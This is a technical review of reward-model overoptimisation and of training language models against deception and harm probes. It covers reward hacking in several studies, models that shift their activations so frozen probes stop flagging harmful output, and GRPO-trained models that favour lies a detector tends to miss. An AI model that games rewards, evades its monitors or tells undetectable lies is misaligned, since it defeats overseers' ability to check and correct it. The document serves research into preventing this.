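*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this linearity. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. About two thirds are legal and policy pairs, in which the flawed response keeps the length and structure of the sound one but, for example, cites fake authority or drops necessary caveats. Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs. One of them did so only 21% of the time when the flaw was a missing caveat.

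Their method changes only w, in three steps:

1. Find the training pairs in which the reward model scores the flawed response higher.
2. For each type of flaw, average the difference between the two activation vectors over those pairs, which gives one direction.
3. Compute w_new = w − αPw, where P projects onto the space that these directions span.

Setting α to 1 removes the effect of those directions on the head's score. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, and all eight values were between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edited heads penalize responses for those directions.

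Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the types of flaw they targeted, 13.7 points more than from fine-tuning the reward model on similar examples. They also report a gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models. Their model-by-model results imply larger gains, of about 24.0, 16.6 and 5.3 points respectively, and they don't explain the difference. Nearly half of the RM-Bench gain in those results comes from a single model. On untargeted flaws, three of the eight models got worse, by at most 1.9 points.

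The edit left the activations unchanged and the head linear, so a much better linear head was already possible. By the model-by-model figures, the edit removed nearly two thirds of the errors on the targeted flaws. Those errors came from the w that training produced, and fixing them didn't require a more complex head. The edit needed examples of each type of flaw, which a developer won't have for a flaw nobody has noticed. Removing only a direction for general style, estimated by comparing long responses with short ones, didn't help. The researchers didn't use the edited heads to train a policy, which would be a much harder test.

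### More expressive preference models

A general preference model drops the single score. It gives each response a vector and computes a preference from the two vectors together. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use one of these. In the simplest version, each response is an angle θ on a circle:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ sin(θ_A − θ_B))

If C is at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°, each response is 120° ahead of the one it beats. With λ set to 0.8, the formula gives the winner a two-thirds probability of being preferred in all three pairs, so the model can represent the cycle. Running such a model takes little more compute than running an ordinary reward model, since it still processes each response only once.

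The cost is in the data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that general preference models can be easier to exploit than scalar ones, and illustrate the point with a toy calculation. Take K responses and collect n labels for each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Assume that a scalar reward really does govern the choices, with P(i preferred to j) = ½ + r_i − r_j. A general estimator uses the observed share of wins for each pair on its own. A scalar estimator averages all of a response's comparisons to get its reward, then takes differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error of each is no more than

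general: √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

scalar: √(2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / nK²)

With 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Responses | General estimator | Scalar estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

As the number of responses K grows, the general model's error bound rises slowly because there are more pairs it could misjudge. The scalar model's bound falls because each reward draws on K − 1 comparisons. The gap between the bounds grows roughly with the square root of K, and larger errors give a policy more to exploit.

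Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic, and it favours the scalar model. It assumes that a scalar reward is correct, compares upper bounds instead of actual errors, and treats every pair separately, whereas a real preference model shares what it learns across pairs through its vectors. If the scalar assumption is false, the comparison can reverse. In the two-thirds cycle, a scalar model is wrong by one sixth on every pair, however many labels it is trained on. The general bound for three responses, which doesn't depend on the scalar assumption, drops below one sixth at 87 labels per pair. This is the usual trade-off between approximation error and estimation error, and the better choice depends on the number of labels.

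In experiments by Umer and colleagues, the general model's extra dimensions seem to have helped only with a training method designed to use them. With an existing method, policies trained on the 8-billion-parameter general model wrote answers 65% longer than those trained on a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, and their length-corrected win rate was slightly lower (39.0% against 40.4%). With a new method that rescales each dimension of preference separately, the general model reached 56.5%, against 41.9% for Bradley-Terry with a standard method. Restricting the general model to one dimension lowered the new method's result to 44.2%.

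### When a single score is the better choice

A single score works well when raters share a standard and differ mainly through error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. That noise assumption is reasonable for people checking arithmetic but poor for people judging political arguments. Swamy and colleagues argue that simple reward functions are easier to learn from preference data, but they accept that the Bradley-Terry model isn't a reasonable assumption for comparisons pooled across raters.

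A single reward score is also the safer choice when labels are scarce. Datasets such as HH-RLHF offer two responses per prompt, and a preference cycle needs at least three, so a general preference model would have to infer cycles from other prompts. A restriction can even help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) limits the reward head to a sparse sum of non-negative factors. This makes the head less flexible than an ordinary linear one, and the paper reports that it is harder to exploit.

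More expressive models are worth using when many raters judge the same responses and disagree in stable ways. Even then, the format of the data may matter more than the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that pairwise comparisons can't in general reveal which groups the raters belong to, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, if half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six orders are equally common.

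If the developer knows the hidden context, the easiest fix is to add it to the input. In the 60/40 example, a reward model that also received the rater's group could fit both rankings with ordinary scores. The developer would still have to decide which group's scores to use.

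## How a policy changes when trained against a limited reward model

A reward model's errors do limited harm when it only ranks existing responses. Training a policy against its scores is riskier, because the policy keeps changing in whatever way raises them, even if qualities the scores don't measure get worse.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the reward depends on only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the reward rises with each attribute it includes, and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, trading a little of it for an included one would raise the reward, so the state wouldn't be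 final.

Suppose a policy divides a budget of 10 between a and b, where b must be at least 0.01. The true value is ln a + ln b, but the reward equals a.

| a (the reward) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the policy starts at a = 1, raising the reward also raises the true value until the split is even, where the true value is highest. After that, the true value falls as the reward rises, slowly at first. Over the last 0.09 of reward, less than 1% of the total, the true value falls by about 2.3.

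Driving b to its minimum isn't always harmful. If the true value were a + b, every split would be worth 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee harm. For any level of true value, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set (closed and bounded), and the floor on an unmentioned attribute must be low enough. Loosely, the first condition means that a large enough change in any direction ends somewhere impossible or bad. When it holds, lowering the floor far enough makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. In the example, each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the true value by another 2.3.

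The theorem doesn't depend on why b is missing. The reward model's hypothesis class may be unable to express b, b may never have varied in the training data, or the developer may have forgotten to include it.

A reward that can include only one attribute may still be good enough if the developer keeps updating it. At a = 1 and b = 9, a little more of a is worth nine times as much as the same amount of b, so rewarding a alone is right at first. A developer who stops at a = 5 gets the best possible split, even though the reward can't express the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version, in which the developer always rewards the attributes that currently matter most. The result requires that the policy change slowly between updates and not waste resources.

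### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that optimisation runs to completion and that only the reward shapes the result. But language models start training with many useful habits, and developers usually stop early or penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model a policy whose behaviour depends partly on the reward and partly on the true objective. Such a policy puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, but not necessarily the minimum. They trace the idea to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

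In the example, suppose the reward is ln a and has the same influence on behaviour as the true value. The policy then gives b half as much weight as a, which gives a = 6.67 and b = 3.33. The true value is 3.10, close to the maximum of 3.22. If the reward has nine times as much influence, the true value falls to 2.11, and at 99 times it falls to −0.02.

The theorem also assumes that the reward omits some attributes completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites Neth's objection that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. A reward learned from human comparisons probably depends at least weakly on most things that raters notice. Even a weak dependence helps in the example, where giving b 1% of a's weight raises the final true value from −2.30 to −0.02.

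However, weak dependence does not guarantee a good outcome. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a reward can be wrong about a single state and still lead full optimisation to the worst one. In their example, a railway junction has four switch settings. The reward matches human values on three but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The proof shows that such rewards exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

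The assumption of a fixed budget is also doubtful for language models. Training can make a policy both clearer and more accurate, so a quality missing from the reward may improve along with those the reward includes. The theorem fits best late in training, when the easy improvements have run out and the policy can gain more reward only by trading some qualities for others.

### Larger agents and hand-written rewards

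In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the results of training on a flawed reward change as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of very different sizes on them. With five of the nine, larger agents earned less of the true reward, and in four of those five the true reward fell suddenly as agent size increased.

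One of the sudden falls occurred in a traffic simulation where the agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, as a stand-in for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This kept the average speed high because the more numerous highway cars didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers never reached their destination.

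A simulation of COVID policy is closer to the theorem. The reward counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it had a political cost.

The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, even for agents that had learned to exploit the flaw. A developer who checked only the correlation could easily have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, and every detector scored an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task.

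Four of the nine flawed rewards did not cause this damage. In the Atari game Riverraid, for instance, one reward favoured surviving without shooting. Larger agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their true score.

The damage came from what the rewards left out or misstated. All nine were fixed formulas, so neither a shortage of training data nor errors on unfamiliar inputs can explain it.

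### Reward-model size

Learned rewards are harder to study because measuring their errors takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model's "gold" scores labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The paper then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

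They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved the policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score, R, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

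reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the gains diminish. They fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000 and found that it held up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero at d = 7.39. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.48 and raises the gain there to 1.79.

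In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of α fitted every reward-model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A larger reward model therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall, and the score peaked higher.

Policy size seemed to matter much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews research on reward hacking and scale and finds the same split, with more capable agents often exploiting flawed rewards more and larger reward models producing better results.

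Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the start, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### The number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the divergence budget, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed from the starting policy (d² in the notation above). They prove that

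gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The highest of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A divergence budget of K is enough to pick the best of about e^K responses. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p are relevant to the prompt, they give information about only about 2pM responses to it. The smaller of e^K and 2pM therefore limits how many responses the policy can usefully choose from. Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the gain grows at this rate, so apart from constants, performance grows as the square root of the smaller of log(comparisons) and the divergence budget.

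More data therefore raises the limit slowly. With p = 0.01, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it from 2.47σ to 4.45σ, an 80% increase for a thousand times as much data. The law also suggests that K, the budget for how far the policy may move, should grow with ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. A much larger budget risks optimising errors in the reward model.

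The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-log formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root.

The formula fitted all three proxy sizes, but each fit has its own two constants, so size may still matter. The theorem doesn't limit the capacity of the reward model, so it describes only how much worse an ideal learner would do with limited data. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the law still needs testing on policies that change through training.

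### Judge size and policy size

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Each of their reward models is a language model with no reward head that judges which of two stories is better. "Answer-Only" judges give a verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. The two kinds also had different training, so the reasoning itself may not explain any difference between them.

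A "Gold" judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. Policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then wrote pairs of stories and learned to favour the one a smaller judge preferred. The Gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the Gold judge prefers the higher-rated stage's story.

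Using a judge larger than the policy still helped. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak Gold rating of 1,488 with an Answer-Only judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The 231-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about 79% of comparisons. With Thinking judges, the policy's peak rating was slightly higher with the 8-billion-parameter judge than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

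Larger policies generally reached their peak Gold rating earlier in training. Under a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion policy had the highest peak, near step 130. The 4-billion policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded window. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The Gold rating had been 577 ten steps earlier, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

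This may not contradict what Gao and colleagues found about policy size. They compared peaks by distance from the starting policy, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a larger policy might move further in each step. The newer study's surviving distance measurements aren't reliable enough to settle the question.

Accuracy on fixed data was a poor guide to which judge would train the best policy. Thinking judges agreed with the Gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size, but Answer-Only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Averaged over all eight, their peak was 126 points higher. In a separate test, a version of a Thinking judge saved partway through training trained a better policy than a later version did, although its accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

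Part of the Answer-Only judges' advantage may come from preferences they share with the Gold judge, which is also Answer-Only and comes from the same model family. A different judge with 235 billion parameters preferred the stories from Answer-Only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Stories can also receive a high Gold rating despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line.

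Letting the policy move further sometimes helped. With an Answer-Only judge, weakening the penalty for leaving the starting policy raised the peak Gold rating from about 360 to about 1,120 over the range tested. A developer who fixed a tight limit in advance would have missed most of that gain.

### Capacity, data and shift

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to compressing complicated human goals into simple scores. It lists limited model capacity as one cause of this compression, alongside pass-or-fail checks and limited context. The experiments above give some idea of how much limited capacity contributes, though they don't measure it directly.

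Larger reward models may do better partly because smaller ones lack the capacity to represent the function (approximation error), and partly because a larger pretrained model learns the same function from fewer examples (estimation error). If capacity were the limit, a small reward model would stop improving with more data while a larger one still did better. In Gao and colleagues' study, reward models of every size were close to chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The most likely cases of a capacity limit are two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which the researchers excluded because their accuracy was near chance.

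Limited data can reduce the gain from training without making the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, the gold score then rises half as much as the proxy score, however high the proxy score goes. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise can't explain a falling gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, as the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

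Optimising a policy against a reward model can turn a rare scoring error into most of the policy's output. For a common training objective, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the optimised policy as the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled. Suppose the starting policy's responses are all equally good, and the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 correctly but the other one 10 points too high. With a multiplier of e^(score/2), the overrated response's share grows from 0.1% to 13%. With e^score, it grows to 96%, even though the error would barely change an average over the original responses.

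*From Approximation to Emergence* calls the extra error from such a shift the reward model's generalization gap. Collecting new comparisons from the changed policy and retraining the reward model on them can reduce this gap. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the gold score if each round worked as well as the first. However, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, but with smaller gains each time. Any damage that new data removes can't have come from the reward model's limited capacity. That limit could explain the remaining damage, but the gains may also shrink because the policy has less left to improve.

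A judge's training method and format matter as well as its size. Answer-Only and Thinking judges trained from the same base models differed by an average of 126 points, close to the 145 points that Raychev and colleagues' fit associates with doubling an Answer-Only judge's parameter count.

On this evidence, limited data and shift probably cause more of the damage than limited capacity, at least for reward models with billions of parameters. The causes interact, because shift often causes harm by moving the policy to responses where the reward model already has a large error, and that error may come from too little data or too small a model class.

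The experiments with gold reward models probably understate the harm from one capacity limit, which is that a proxy with one output must reduce raters' preferences to a single number. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used a gold model that gives each response a single score, which such a proxy can in principle match exactly. It can't match real raters who disagree or whose preferences form cycles, so these experiments don't measure the harm from that mismatch.

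## How a model changes when trained against a probe

A developer can train a model on a probe's score as well as a reward model's, for example by penalising the model whenever a deception probe gives a high reading. This can help because a probe may detect something the text doesn't show. But training also changes the activations the probe reads, so the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

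### The geometry of a probe penalty

If training moves the activation vector h by δ, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by exactly w · δ. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, h can therefore move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

The probe's score can fall in two broad ways. The model can write different text, which produces different activations, or it can represent the same text differently.

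Suppose a probe scores harmful responses +2 and harmless ones −2, and the penalty is zero for any score of −1 or below. If training shifts every activation vector against w so that all scores drop by 3, harmful responses score −1 and harmless ones −5. The penalty is then zero, and the model's output can stay the same if later layers adjust for the shift. With a threshold of 0, the probe's recall falls from 100% to 0%. Its AUROC is still 1 because the order of the scores hasn't changed, and adding 3 to the probe's offset would restore the original scores.

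Adding more probes doesn't remove the problem. If 16 linear probes on a 4,096-dimensional activation have linearly independent weights, a single shift in the activation can lower all 16 scores by 3, and 4,080 independent directions still affect none of the scores.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, using probes as the only alignment signal. In the harmfulness experiments, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. In the honesty experiments, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

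At each step the model answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful (or inviting dishonesty), and the probes score every token of the answers. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β × KL

Here zₖ is probe k's score. A token adds nothing once every probe scores it at −1 or lower. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the trained one on ordinary, harmless exchanges, and β (4 or 16) sets how strongly the loss discourages changes on those exchanges. The probes stay fixed during each update of the model, but gradients pass through their scores into the model's weights.

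The study concentrates on two detectors, a single linear probe and a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features of the activations. The set flags a token if any of its 16 probes does. Each detector was either frozen or refitted after every step, starting from the previous weights or from scratch. For harmfulness, every refit used the same 1,500 labelled responses, processed by the current model.

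Libon and colleagues measured harm mainly with StrongREJECT, in which a language model rates from 0 to 1 how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful request. From each run, they chose the training step with the least harm on 100 prompts, considering only steps where the model kept at least 95% of its original score on three tests of general ability. They then tested the model from that step on 40 other harmful prompts.

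| Probes during training | Detector | Harm score, Mistral | Harm score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | One linear | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Frozen | 16 non-linear | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refitted, continuing | One linear | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Refitted, continuing | 16 non-linear | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | One linear | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Refitted from scratch | 16 non-linear | 0.05 | 0.22 |

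When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on the first 100 prompts stayed above 0.40 in every run. The activations for harmful and harmless responses remained separable, but both groups moved across the fixed boundary together, much as in the example above.

Refitting removes the benefit of such a shift, because the new probe separates the labelled responses again wherever they have moved. To keep the loss low, the model has to make its own answers look more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. It can do this by writing harmless answers. It could also represent the two kinds of example so similarly that no probe could tell them apart, the outcome that critics of the method fear.

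Linear probes fitted from scratch after training performed about as well as probes on the original models. Their AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Each figure is for the best layer in the model. The harmfulness probes were tested on existing text from a dataset, so their results show that the trained models still distinguish harmful text when they process it. The results are less direct evidence that a probe would catch whatever harmful answers the trained models still write.

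The refitted linear probes rotated by as much as 90°, so their final weights were almost unrelated to the original ones. Some of this rotation may not reflect a change in how the model represents the concept, since two probes for the same concept can point in quite different directions even on an unchanged model.

### How much the extra capacity helped

The frozen detectors failed because the training itself had produced a distribution shift, as with the reward models, and not because they lacked capacity. The set of 16 non-linear probes did slightly worse than the single linear one on both models. After the models were trained against a frozen linear probe, a fresh linear probe detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama. The linear class therefore still contained a good detector, but the frozen probe had the wrong parameters for the changed model.

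Among refitted probes, the richer detector did better in three of the four comparisons in the table, and worse when Libon and colleagues refitted from scratch on Llama. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked plainly. The original model was honest on 47% of the 100 prompts. Training against refitted probes raised this to 63% with single linear probes, 70% with sets of non-linear probes and 75% with sets of linear probes. Using several probes seems to have mattered more here than making them non-linear.

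These differences are uncertain. The linear-probe version of Llama that scored 0.22 in the table scored 0.35 on the same 40 prompts in another of the paper's tests, so gaps of 0.1 or so could be noise. With 100 honesty prompts, the gap between 63% and 75% is a little under two standard errors, and Libon and colleagues used those same prompts to choose the best training step. When they compared whole training runs instead of selected steps, all four types of detector gave similar trade-offs between harm and general ability. Changing the number of non-linear probes from 1 to 64 also made little difference. Capacity had at most a small effect compared with the large effect of refitting.

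### Side effects

The loss specifies what the activations shouldn't look like but doesn't define a good answer. The trained models rarely refused harmful requests outright (at most 1% of responses at the selected steps with continuously refitted probes) and often reinterpreted them instead. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a chicken recipe and called it a "bomb dish". Other answers looked compliant but had no usable content, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text such as endless repetition. StrongREJECT gives all of these a low score, so part of the improvement in the table comes from broken answers. With the honesty training, answers stayed coherent and relevant.

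In another recipe answer, a fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. It could equally mean that the probe responds partly to vocabulary, as the probes for malicious prompts did.

The safety gains were also easy to undo. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the harm score of the Llama model trained against 16 continuously refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same further training raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has ordinary safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode the small set of added weights that held the safety behaviour.

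### Penalising the score or rewarding the response

Frozen probes can work if the training method uses their scores differently. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why by splitting the gradient into two parts. Let c(y) be the penalty that the probe's score puts on a response y, and π(y) the probability that the model writes y. Then

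gradient of the average penalty = average of c(y) ∇log π(y) + average of ∇c(y)

The first term makes heavily penalised responses less likely. The second lowers the penalty on a response by moving activations across the probe's boundary, without changing the response itself. A developer can remove the second term by blocking gradients through the probe's score, so that the score is treated as a plain number like any other reward. The activations can still drift as the model's weights change, but nothing directly pushes them toward the safe side of the probe.

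In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding tasks with flawed tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the flaws. They also trained it with monitors, which they prepared on the original model, froze, and used to reduce the reward for flagged text. With the monitors, exploitation stayed near zero for 720 training steps in all three repetitions, and the model solved more held-out problems honestly than it did after training without a monitor.

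When gradients flowed through the frozen monitors, known examples of exploitation had stopped setting off the original alarms by step 720. With the reward-only method, the main monitor still caught nearly all of them.

That monitor is a small network that follows the activations from token to token, so it has much more capacity than a linear probe. A frozen linear probe suppressed exploitation about as well, but was worse at detecting it afterwards. With a third monitor, based on the difference between average activations with and without exploitation, the reward collapsed. So blocking the gradient doesn't make every simple monitor usable.

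Fel and colleagues report a similar contrast on reward hacking. Allowing gradients through the score badly damaged the original detector, even though the hacking stopped. Refitting a linear probe restored detection. On Libon and colleagues' harmlessness task, they also tried a single fixed direction, read from a frozen copy of the original model and used only as a reward. This produced a less harmful model than the continuously updated probes they tested, at the same level of general ability, and detection worked better afterwards. Because the score comes from running the frozen copy on the text, changes in the trained model's activations can't affect it. Most of the team work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in this kind of training, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

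### When the concept moves

Fel and colleagues also saw a concept move during training, in an image model learning to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training set appeared on a land background and every water bird on water, so the model could learn to predict the labels from either the bird or the background. They penalised the model's dependence on the direction that encoded the background. This penalty differs from one on a probe's score, but it has the same weakness because it covers only one direction.

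While the direction was held fixed, the model gradually encoded the background along another one. When Fel and colleagues recalculated the direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. In a simplified linear model, they show that the new encoding grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining errors on its task, so a concept comes back quickly if it would still help with the task, and hardly at all otherwise. How often a probe needs refitting depends on this rate and on the speed of training.

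In one comparison, an intervention on the activations did create a capacity mismatch. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which removes a concept by making the average activations with and without it equal, to a middle layer of the same image model. A refitted linear probe then detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. The information had moved into how activations varied together, which a weighted sum can't detect. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. None of the penalties the researchers tested at that layer created this mismatch, and even the original direction kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

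### Detector recall and the training outcome

A detector can also influence training by helping to label the data, without supplying any gradient or direct reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a linear lie detector and 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. They simulated raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. The raters valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful response at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

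They trained models on the resulting preferences using GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from the scores a reward model gives them. In DPO, the model learns directly from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it never tries out responses of its own.

Under GRPO, the rate of deception changed sharply with the detector's recall. When recall was below about 70%, more than 85% of the trained model's responses were deceptive. When recall was 95%, one model lied in only 8% of its responses. Under DPO, the rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall and rose gradually as recall fell.

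The rewards alone don't explain why the change came at 0.7. If a model can't tell which lies the detector will catch, lying earns an average of 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r at recall r. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more only when r is below one third. At a recall of 0.7, indiscriminate lying would earn −0.1. The GRPO models must therefore have learned to favour lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss, just as a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors. This fits Cundy and Gleave's explanation that GRPO, unlike DPO, gives the model direct feedback on its attempts.

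Activation drift can't explain the undetected lies, because the detector always used the original model's activations. It would have missed the same lies before training began.

Cundy and Gleave varied recall by moving the detector's threshold, without changing its capacity. Allowing up to 25% false alarms raised recall from about 35% to 99.8%. In their scheme, a false alarm only sends a truthful response to a more careful and expensive reviewer, so a developer could get a much safer outcome by adding review time instead of enlarging the detector. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also brought deception down toward zero at a recall of around 70%, but it made much less difference at around 90%.

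They recommend a recall above 90%, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. The exact thresholds probably depend on the data. Every lie in the dataset contradicts something in the prompt, the raters follow a fixed formula, and the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters.

### Loss of detection without a penalty

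Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also used probes to label training data. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic comment, then trained it with DPO to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from a text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

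| Source of scores | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and the retrained probes were fitted to the changed model. Both did worst after training with the text classifier, which involved no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score helps preserve the distinction the probe detects. That is possible, but each result comes from a single run, and they warn that the results are noisy.

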